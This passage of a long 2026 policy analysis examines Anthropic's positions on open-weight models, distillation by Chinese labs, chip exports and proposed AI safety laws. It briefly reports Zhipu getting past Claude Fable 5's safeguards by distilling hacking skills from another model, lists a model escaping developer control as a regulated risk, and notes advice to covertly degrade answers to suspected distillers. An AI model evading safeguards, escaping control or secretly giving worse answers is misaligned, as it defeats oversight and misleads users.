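The New York Times reported that Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, and Anthropic declined to comment. The report seems to contradict Amodei, but a company can oppose a ban on open weights and still ask for limits on China's access to chips or penalties for distillation. One of those penalties, however, might work much like a ban. Amodei asked for "policy interventions" to deter industrial-scale distillation, and Bessent was threatening to put the companies responsible on the Entity List. If Moonshot had been listed, an American startup could have lost access to future versions of Kimi even without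 a ban on open weights. Amodei did not say whether he supported listing Moonshot.

Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, also criticised Anthropic's stance. *Anthropic's Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir's Karp* (Revell, 2026) presented Amodei's post as a response. Amodei did not name any of his critics in the post.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya made a more specific criticism in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*. It accepted that rules should apply only above a certain level of capability, with smaller developers exempt, but thought AI labs should not set that level by themselves. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warned that American rules which penalise open models would favour closed ones and leave other countries to lead in open models. Amodei's tests might favour closed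 models even if they treated everyone alike, because Anthropic can respond to a bad result by adding classifiers and monitoring to its service, while an open developer has to make the model itself safe before release. Someone who thinks open models are more dangerous will see that as the tests working properly, but it would also help Anthropic's business.

Anthropic's opponents had money at stake too. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power.

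### Had Anthropic made the same argument in June?

On July 27, Constantin wrote in The Next Web that Anthropic had made the letter's argument "on its own behalf" when the government took Fable offline. The comparison has some merit. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said that defenders used the disputed capability every day to keep systems safe. Stan (2026) reported in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that the security experts who protested in June also argued that the order disarmed defenders. In July, the letter's signatories said much the same about open models. They also wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and Anthropic had complained that the government's evidence showed no harmful result.

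But Anthropic's defence of Fable depended on the model being closed. Anthropic said it had put strong safeguards on Fable, kept customer data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and could detect and shut down attacks. Moonshot can do none of this for a copy of Kimi K3 running on someone else's computer. Anthropic did not claim that broad access is safe in general, and it had restricted Mythos 5 to trusted partners, which makes no sense if you think wide access always favours defenders.

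Anthropic was also fairly consistent about what the government should do. In June it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a proper legal process. In July Amodei opposed a ban and asked for tests that would apply to Anthropic's models too. The charge of inconsistency is therefore mostly wrong, although Anthropic relied on the benefits to defenders in June and stressed the doubts about them in July.

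Constantin could have made a better case from the shutdown itself. One government order had cut off every Fable user, a good example of the single points of failure the signatories had warned about. A customer running an open model would have kept working. Willison thought the letter's fear of government restrictions was reasonable "given what happened to Claude Fable 5". Anthropic knew this danger better than any of the signatories, but Amodei, who accepted their point about customer control, did not mention the shutdown.

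### What Washington did next

The administration had started to change its approach before Amodei's post. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), published the same day as the letter, reported that officials were defending open models while accusing Moonshot of copying Fable through distillation. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) thought the government seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List. But in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*, an official told Schwartz that talks about listing Moonshot were only preliminary. According to the New York Times, the White House backed off for the time being after the outcry from Silicon Valley and turned to making American models more competitive.

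In early August the White House left open models out of its new framework for voluntary safety reviews. Companies could submit closed models before release, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the text ruled out any reading that would restrict open models after release. Amodei had asked for the same tests for both, and MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, also wanted open models included. Leaving them out means the government may examine a closed model, which its maker can withdraw, while ignoring an equally capable open model that nobody can withdraw. The practical defense of the exclusion is that a voluntary scheme would not have reached Chinese labs anyway, since they have little reason to seek Washington's approval.

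Officials and lawmakers then worked to discourage the use of Chinese models and promote American ones. In September three security agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models (Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026)). The same month, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

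On November 20 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of an investigation they had begun in April. It covered the use of Chinese open-weight models by Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb ran customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support, including an assistant that handled about 80,000 conversations a day. In the parts it reviewed, Bot Mutiny found no allegation that any of the three companies had broken the law. DoorDash had signed the open-weights letter.

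The chairmen compared these models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. American carriers bought it because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison only partly works, because Airbnb ran Qwen on servers in the United States and Alibaba cannot switch off a copy that Airbnb already has. But a company that builds its products around Qwen may come to depend on new versions, and the chairmen noted that some Chinese developers had begun requiring large commercial users to negotiate separate licences. They also feared that the models might behave in ways ordinary tests would miss.

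Their 12 recommendations, as summarised in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), included an American open-weight programme, systematic testing of Chinese models, and a bar on using those models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. The bar might reduce dependence on China, but it would not have stopped whoever attacked the South Korean banks. Amodei made this objection to bans in July. The American programme would give businesses the cheap alternative that the letter's signatories wanted, but if it produced a model as capable as Zhipu's, attackers could download it too.

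## What does Anthropic want done about distillation and chips?

Amodei thought Chinese labs depended on advanced chips and the answers of models such as Claude, both of which they got from the United States. He wanted the government to cut off both instead of banning the labs' finished models. In his July post for Anthropic, he asked the government to stop sales of chipmaking equipment as well as chips, and to act against smuggling and other workarounds.

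### How distillation works

To distil a stronger model, a lab sends that model, called the teacher, a large set of prompts, such as programming tasks or maths problems, and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to predict those answers piece by piece, much as the student earlier learned to predict ordinary text. If the teacher also writes out its reasoning, the student can learn the steps as well as the result. Labs therefore value these reasoning transcripts highly, and Anthropic now makes Claude summarise its reasoning so that stolen transcripts are less useful.

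The student's developer still has to train a basic model on an enormous amount of text. Distillation saves computing power at the next stage, post-training, when the developer teaches the model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Without a teacher, a model may have to attempt a hard problem many times before it produces a solution worth learning from. A teacher supplies a good solution straight away, and it does so on somebody else's chips. Nathan Lambert, who has built open models at the American research institute Ai2, called distillation "a shortcut to more compute" in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

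### Anthropic's accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said the labs had used proxy services that resell access through networks of fake accounts. It said one such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

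In a letter to two senators on June 10, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had seen. According to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 fake accounts between April 22 and June 5. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese labs of distillation in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

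| Lab | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | not accused | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
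| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total; accused of running a proxy service through a shell company |
| SenseTime | not accused | no total; accused of buying transcripts from resellers |

Anthropic traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, payment methods, the technical data attached to requests, and reports from other companies that had seen the same users. Some of the data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic released a new Claude model, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

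In September, Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude and keeping at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests from people who thought they were using Kimi.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News when it reported the first accusations. The Chinese embassy in Washington had denied similar American claims and said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to intellectual property, according to TechRadar. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, who said Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder" behind it. Tian used to run a research institute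 at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. He also argued that distillation is a common technique, which is true but does not address the charge about fake accounts.

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's records, and the company has a commercial interest in the accusations. But its main competitors have complained of the same thing. OpenAI told a House committee on February 12, before Anthropic's first accusations, that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs, TechInformed reported. Google also published an account of distillation attempts this year. The campaigns seem very likely to have taken place, but how much the accused labs gained from them is much less certain.

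### Why Amodei links distillation to chips

AI developers have found that models improve fairly predictably as they use more computing power to train them, a pattern known as scaling laws. China can make only a limited number of advanced chips, so Amodei concluded that it cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. Distillation loosens this limit because it lets a lab build a much better model than its chips would normally allow. Amodei thought distillation could bring Chinese labs within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it.

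Some people who disagree with Anthropic about distillation agree that chips hold Chinese labs back. Lambert thought restricting chip sales would be "far more impactful" than trying to stop distillation, which he considered almost impossible to prevent. But Chinese labs had ways around the chip limits, including smuggling and renting computing power in other countries. Legal sales explain little of their recent progress. Two days before Moonshot released Kimi K3, Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress that exports to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)).

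In February, Anthropic had also claimed that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, so chip limits would reduce it. This is the weakest part of the argument, because Claude's answers come from chips run by Anthropic and its cloud partners. A Chinese lab needs its own chips to train on those answers, but the fewer it has, the more it gains from using answers generated on someone else's. Lambert pointed out that gaining access to a banned AI service is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors. Chip limits therefore probably encourage distillation, which is a better reason to act on both than the one Anthropic gave.

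Anthropic also used distillation to defend the chip controls. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with a reported training cost of about $6 million. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* describes the debate that followed about whether China had found a better way to build AI. If it had, limiting its chips would achieve little. Anthropic replied that such advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. This reply could explain almost any result, since a weak Chinese model could be attributed to the controls and a strong one to distilling Claude. Testing the claim requires measuring how much distillation contributes.

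### How much can distillation explain?

Lambert used the February figures to make a rough estimate that MiniMax and Moonshot had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3, an open model he had worked on, used 20 billion at the comparable stage of training. He thought the data MiniMax and Moonshot had collected could noticeably improve a model, but doubted that it was crucial. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to make almost no difference.

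The later figures are much higher. At Lambert's rate of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's two-week total in July was about 80 times what Anthropic had attributed to it in February, so Lambert's dismissal of its campaign is out of date. But the amount of data is a poor guide to its value. Some of the exchanges were ordinary customer requests, and Lambert noted that training on a strong teacher model's answers sometimes makes the student model worse.

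The growing importance of reinforcement learning is the strongest reason to doubt that distillation explains most of China's progress. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check and learns from its successes. Another model's answers cannot replace those attempts. A researcher at the AI company Zyphra argued in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that distilled answers mostly give a model a head start, and that DeepSeek had shown it could train a reasoning model without them. The researcher acknowledged that Zyphra also distils other companies' models, because paying human experts is slower and more expensive.

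Anthropic has a partial answer, having found Alibaba using Claude to help build environments for reinforcement learning, and Zhipu using it to write tasks and judge answers. A teacher model can therefore help with this kind of training without supplying the attempts. Lambert doubted that this helped much. Anthropic's representative, Klein, told Fox News that the labs' gains were "substantial" but that the company could not quantify them precisely.

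Distillation probably helps most in fields where American models are far ahead. Lambert gave advanced physics as an example in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, and cybersecurity may be another. Anthropic said that Zhipu first tried to distill hacking skills from Claude Fable 5, gave up because of the safeguards, and then distilled them from another American lab's best model before releasing GLM 5.3. That might help explain how Zhipu's newest model rivaled Mythos Preview at building exploits by September, though Zhipu could also have improved it in other ways.

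The American government makes a much stronger claim. In their September advisory on the Chinese campaigns, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) called distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Those show how much the companies wanted the data, but don't establish how much it helped them. The agencies also said DeepSeek had used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out before either of those two models existed. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but they did not say so.

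The agencies also said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable had been available for only about 18 days when Moonshot released K3, and Lambert thought it came out too late to have had any real effect on K3. Anthropic's September account does not support the agencies' claim either, since the only attempt to distil Fable it describes is Zhipu's. Moonshot may well have learned a lot from older Claude models, but the evidence that K3 is a copy of Fable is poor.

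A convincing test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with Claude's answers and one without, and compare the results. Anthropic said its own research had found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs collected, but it did not say how large the gains were.

If distillation is a head start, ending it would slow some labs but not stop them. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, expected a "temporary setback" that would hurt independent labs more than large technology companies with plenty of their own data. He has also suggested that some distillation helps the United States, because labs that rely on copying may never learn how to take the lead. Amodei, too, thought a distiller could not overtake its teacher. Lambert was less sure, because he believed an earlier Claude Sonnet had surpassed the larger Opus partly by learning from it. If he is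 right, Anthropic has more reason to worry about distillation than Amodei admitted.

### Ordinary practice and pirated books

Nvidia's open-weights letter called distillation "a widely used technique", part of a long tradition of building on existing technology, and asked policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. But it also said that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" raise legitimate concerns, which the government should address through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". Amodei said he wanted this too. Anthropic had itself called distillation "widely used and legitimate" in February.

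The letter's description was accurate. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) found the technique throughout the training of that year's frontier models, often with a large model teaching a smaller one from the same company. Companies also distil their competitors' models. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, Musk answered, "Partly." Lambert recounted the exchange in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* and argued that the real offence was hacking and the use of false identities, and that people should call it that. He feared that careless laws against "distillation attacks" would hurt American academics and small companies, while Chinese labs carried on as before. Lambert was not neutral, since Interconnects had signed the letter.

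OpenAI and Google could therefore sign the letter and still agree with Anthropic about fake accounts. The harder cases involve customers who pay under their real names and break only the terms of service, which generally forbid using a model's answers to build a competitor. Lambert said companies had rarely enforced this rule. Neither Amodei nor the signatories said whether the government should enforce it.

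Critics also thought Anthropic was the wrong company to complain. Authors had accused it of downloading books in bulk from pirate libraries to train its models, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle their lawsuit. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) put the settlement at around $3,000 a book for roughly 500,000 works.

The comparison is fair, because Anthropic objects to how Chinese labs obtained Claude's answers, just as the authors objected to how Anthropic obtained their books. Anthropic paid the authors only after they sued. That history damages its claim to be an innocent victim, but it doesn't make the fake accounts acceptable, and it has no bearing on whether distillation helps China's military. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst whose proposal Willison quoted in July, wanted American law to let AI companies train on any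 data they collect but stop them from forbidding distillation, at least by American companies. Such a law would protect Anthropic from authors but remove some of its protection from competitors.

### Nvidia's case for selling chips to China

Nvidia was the most important opponent of Amodei's other proposal. Its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, said in April that "to concede that market" would be a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The strategic argument for selling chips to China is that Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Chinese chipmakers, which can use the money to improve their products. China would then become less dependent on the United States.

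Whether this is right depends on what holds Chinese chipmakers back. If they mainly lack customers, an American ban gives them some. But if they lack the machines to make advanced chips, extra customers will not help much, and every Nvidia chip sold to China adds to what Chinese labs can train. Amodei takes the second view, so he wants to withhold the machines as well.

Nvidia also had commercial reasons to want the sales. Its support for open models fits the same interest. *Open-source AI without Jensen* (Lambert, 2026) explains that Nvidia does not want a few large customers to dominate AI, because they could design their own chips and reduce its profits. Anthropic's position would also protect its own business, by leaving its Chinese competitors with fewer chips and less access to Claude.

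### What the government has done

The government has mostly issued warnings about distillation, and none of the measures described here punished a Chinese company. In April, White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026), and the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. In September, the security agencies advised AI companies to share information and to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers could hinder a Chinese lab, but a company that wrongly suspects an ordinary customer would be giving that customer worse answers without saying so.

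Trump had allowed H200 chip sales to China against Anthropic's advice, with a 25% tariff going to the government. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported in November that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

Policy then moved towards Anthropic's position within a few days. Huang resigned on November 12. On November 16 the Commerce Department announced that companies would need licences to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese firms (Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026)). The rule, which takes effect after 90 days, deals with one of the workarounds Amodei had complained about. On November 17, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling H200s in China.

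Nvidia made that decision itself, and the government had not withdrawn its permission. Later that week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were needed, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Anthropic had got much of what it wanted on chips, but partly through an Nvidia policy that the company could reverse.

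## Which AI laws has Anthropic backed, and where did its rivals stand?

Anthropic has supported state laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois, and in June 2026 it proposed a federal regulator that could stop the release of a dangerous model. Based on this record, Axios wrote that no lab had "pushed harder for regulation", which was a fair description in July. But by the autumn OpenAI had come to support mandatory outside audits, and Anthropic was circulating a draft bill that many safety advocates considered weaker than a bill already before the House.

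### What the state laws require

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

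New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, resembles California's law because of changes the governor negotiated. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither law requires an outside evaluator or lets officials block a release. A developer could obey both and still release a dangerous model, provided it described its precautions truthfully and followed them.

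In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei defends starting with such modest laws. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have burdened companies and missed the real dangers. Disclosure, he argues, would produce the evidence for better rules later. This fits Anthropic's lukewarm response in 2024 to SB 1047, a tougher Californian bill that the governor vetoed. By Amodei's own account, Anthropic also helped pass SB 53, RAISE and Illinois' SB 315.

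He thinks disclosure stopped being enough in 2026, mainly because of what Claude Mythos Preview could do in cybersecurity.

### How the companies compare

| | State laws | Outside review of models | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | backed SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | mandatory | yes, with legal limits |
| OpenAI | backed some state bills; at odds with Anthropic in Massachusetts | backed a federal audit requirement in September | not for the evaluator it proposed in June |
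| Google | at odds with Anthropic in Massachusetts | voluntary at first | possible later, through rules on market access |
| Meta | funds campaign groups that favour lighter state rules | chief executive reportedly drafting a proposal in July | same |
| Andreessen Horowitz (investor) | wants one federal framework in their place | prefers rules on harmful uses to rules on building models | opposes licensing of models |

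Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in mid-July that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each published a plan within five weeks, and that all three wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before public release. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called Hassabis's plan "excellent".

Amodei, Hassabis and Altman proposed different kinds of regulator. Amodei wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the government agency that certifies aircraft. Hassabis preferred an equivalent of FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Reviews by the new body would start as voluntary and might later become a condition of selling a model. Altman proposed an American-led international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would certify companies and countries and use access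 to frontier models as leverage.

OpenAI had also published a domestic plan in June, eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a deployment, whereas under Anthropic's plan the government could block or reverse one. The difference matters because under OpenAI's plan a company could release a model even if the evaluator's findings embarrassed it.

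On September 15, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that OpenAI backed only in part. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, OpenAI had never supported a federal requirement of this kind before. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, had reported a day earlier that OpenAI was also the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. So by September, Anthropic was no longer obviously the lab doing the most to get a federal law passed.

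The labs still disagreed about state laws. A Massachusetts proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic disagreed with the other companies about it. Anthropic was presumably the supporter, since it proposes regular independent evaluation in its own plan. If so, OpenAI accepted outside audits in a national law but resisted them in a state one. A company might reasonably do this to avoid fifty different sets of audit rules, but it might also do it because the national law is less likely to pass.

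### Which models would Anthropic's regulator test?

The rules proposed in *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would apply only to developers that build models taking more than 10²⁵ operations to train. A developer would also have to either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Under a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would therefore need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over Anthropic's threshold. That threshold is a tenth of California's, so it would cover models well below the largest, but the second condition excludes nearly every startup and university.

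Covered developers would test for four dangers:

- help with making biological weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- loss of control, where a model acts outside its developer's control
- automated AI research that could speed up the other three

Developers would publish the results, report on their overall risks at least every six months, and hire a qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, use the most capable models and publish a review, including any disagreement with the developer's conclusions. Anthropic worried that developers would shop around for lenient evaluators, and suggested that the government could rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random.

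In his July post on open weights, Amodei called for mandatory pre-release tests of both open and closed models. He would entirely exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and academia.

But a small company can build a powerful model. The framework would exempt a startup that spent $900 million a year on research, earned little and published the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Distillation makes this more likely because it lowers the cost of building a capable model. Anthropic recognised part of the problem and suggested that a threshold based on capabilities might become necessary as training gets cheaper. That threshold would cover the startup only if it replaced the company-size test as well as the compute test.

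Foreign models are harder still to regulate. In a post Anthropic published, Amodei admitted that testing would have to be global to be effective and that China would have to take part. He thought limited cooperation was possible because China does not want AI-designed biological weapons either. Without that cooperation, Congress could stop American companies from using a Chinese open model that had failed the tests or never been tested, but that looks a lot like the ban Amodei rejected in the same post.

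### Who could block a release?

Axios compared Amodei's proposed regulator to the FAA, which must certify a new type of plane before it can carry passengers, and described an agency with the power, from its first day, to block a release immediately. His essay partly supports this description. He writes that frontier models, like planes, should be tested and audited, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of those that fail.

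The framework is more cautious. Anthropic calls its enforcement proposals "a range of options" and says the government could begin with a lighter approach. In the main option, an agency could act if a developer had not published its reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, forbid further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

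Anthropic listed several ways to restrain the agency. It might have to ask a court to impose these remedies, with temporary orders for imminent dangers. It might be forbidden to act on its own view of the risk. It would also have to treat equally capable models alike and ignore anything about a developer that is unrelated to the risks. Anthropic published this three months after suing the Pentagon, and in the same month that the Commerce Department took Fable offline, so it had recent reasons to fear an unfair regulator.

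The framework also does not require the outside evaluator to finish before the model goes on sale. The developer would test each model before release and publish a system card when releasing it. Developers must also engage outside evaluators "regularly", but the evaluator reviews the latest risk report, which may be several months old, so an outsider might not examine a new model until after its release. "Mandatory pre-release testing" therefore describes what Amodei asked for in July better than what Anthropic had drafted in June.

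### Overriding the states

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court instead. Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, became the main demand of Republicans and many technology companies in return for a national AI law.

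Under Anthropic's framework, Congress should preempt state laws only if it passes a law that meets or exceeds the framework's strongest measures, and even then it should override only state rules on the same narrow functions. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of its proposals, adds that states should remain free to address issues such as child safety and consumer protection.

The leading federal proposal came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). After seven weeks of comments, they narrowed the preemption and introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23.

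The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) describes emergency orders against models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day for disobeying one. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the commerce secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Federal officials could not restrict a frontier model on those grounds in any other way. If the act had been law in June, Howard Lutnick probably could not have used an export-control letter to take Fable offline, at least not on the grounds that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

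States would lose the power to impose new catastrophic-risk duties on developers. On September 16 a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Public Citizen and Consumer Reports told Senate leaders not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The groups also wanted the government, "not AI companies", to set binding safety standards.

### Anthropic's own bill

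On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Labs could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

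Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, made the fullest case against the draft. Evaluators would certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them or decide what counts as a safe model. To stop a release, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

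The draft would also override SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, which Anthropic had helped pass, and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin said it made him "viscerally angry".

Anthropic's spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals" in the June framework. This is partly true of blocking, because going through a court was one of the framework's options. But the framework would have let the agency act on an evaluator's finding of serious risk, while the bill makes Commerce prove the danger from scratch. The claim is hard to defend on evaluators and the states. The framework called for published standards for evaluators and explored licensing them, and it made preemption conditional on a federal law at least as strong as the framework's own strongest measures. By that test, Anthropic should have opposed the preemption in its own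 bill.

Hashim liked some parts, including the rules on security and on models that escape containment. He thought the rest came from a company trying to protect itself from an erratic government that had already punished it. That seems right, and the worry is defensible after the events of February and June. But the FRONTIER Act addressed the same worry by requiring the commerce secretary to justify an emergency order promptly, while still letting the secretary act first.

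Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough". The company would revise it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

### Campaign money

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In his June essay, Amodei also promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's new proposals.

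Its main opponent, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its most prominent donors were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donation is poor evidence of OpenAI's policy, though it makes the company's support for regulation look less wholehearted. Meta set up its own super PACs to back state candidates friendly to the industry.

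These sums are what the donors and groups announced, not what they had spent by the November midterms. By these figures, Anthropic's side started with about a fifth as much money as its opponents.

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. In October, Bores and others criticized Anthropic's draft bill, which would have overridden his law.

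### Do such rules protect the incumbents?

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2023 that some AI chief executives wanted regulation because it would create a cartel of government-approved suppliers, protected from startups and open-source competition. Economists call this regulatory capture, and David Sacks accused Anthropic of much the same thing in October 2025. Axios described the mechanism in its July article: unlike a new company, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process.

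The usual reply is that the rules exempt small companies. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said it covered only a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)), and Anthropic's thresholds would have a similar effect. A startup below them would have no paperwork, while Anthropic would have to pay for evaluators, publish its risks and face fines that rise with its global revenue. The rules would therefore be a poor way for Anthropic to burden its smaller competitors.

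The reply works for a startup with fifty employees but less well for a company about to become a serious rival. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year whatever the developer's size. That is 2% of revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million, and about 0.03% for one earning $30 billion. The newcomer would start paying just as it begins to compete at the frontier. But 2% is unlikely to stop a company that can spend a billion dollars on research, and waiting several months for an evaluation might hurt it more than the cost of compliance.

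Incumbents can also benefit from a law that is too weak. Anthropic's October draft would have protected every frontier lab from stricter state rules while requiring little of them. Hashim accused Anthropic of putting its business interests first for this reason, which is almost the reverse of Andreessen's complaint. The June framework and the October draft were different enough for each critic to have a point, though both charges couldn't be true of the same bill.

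### The bills pending in December

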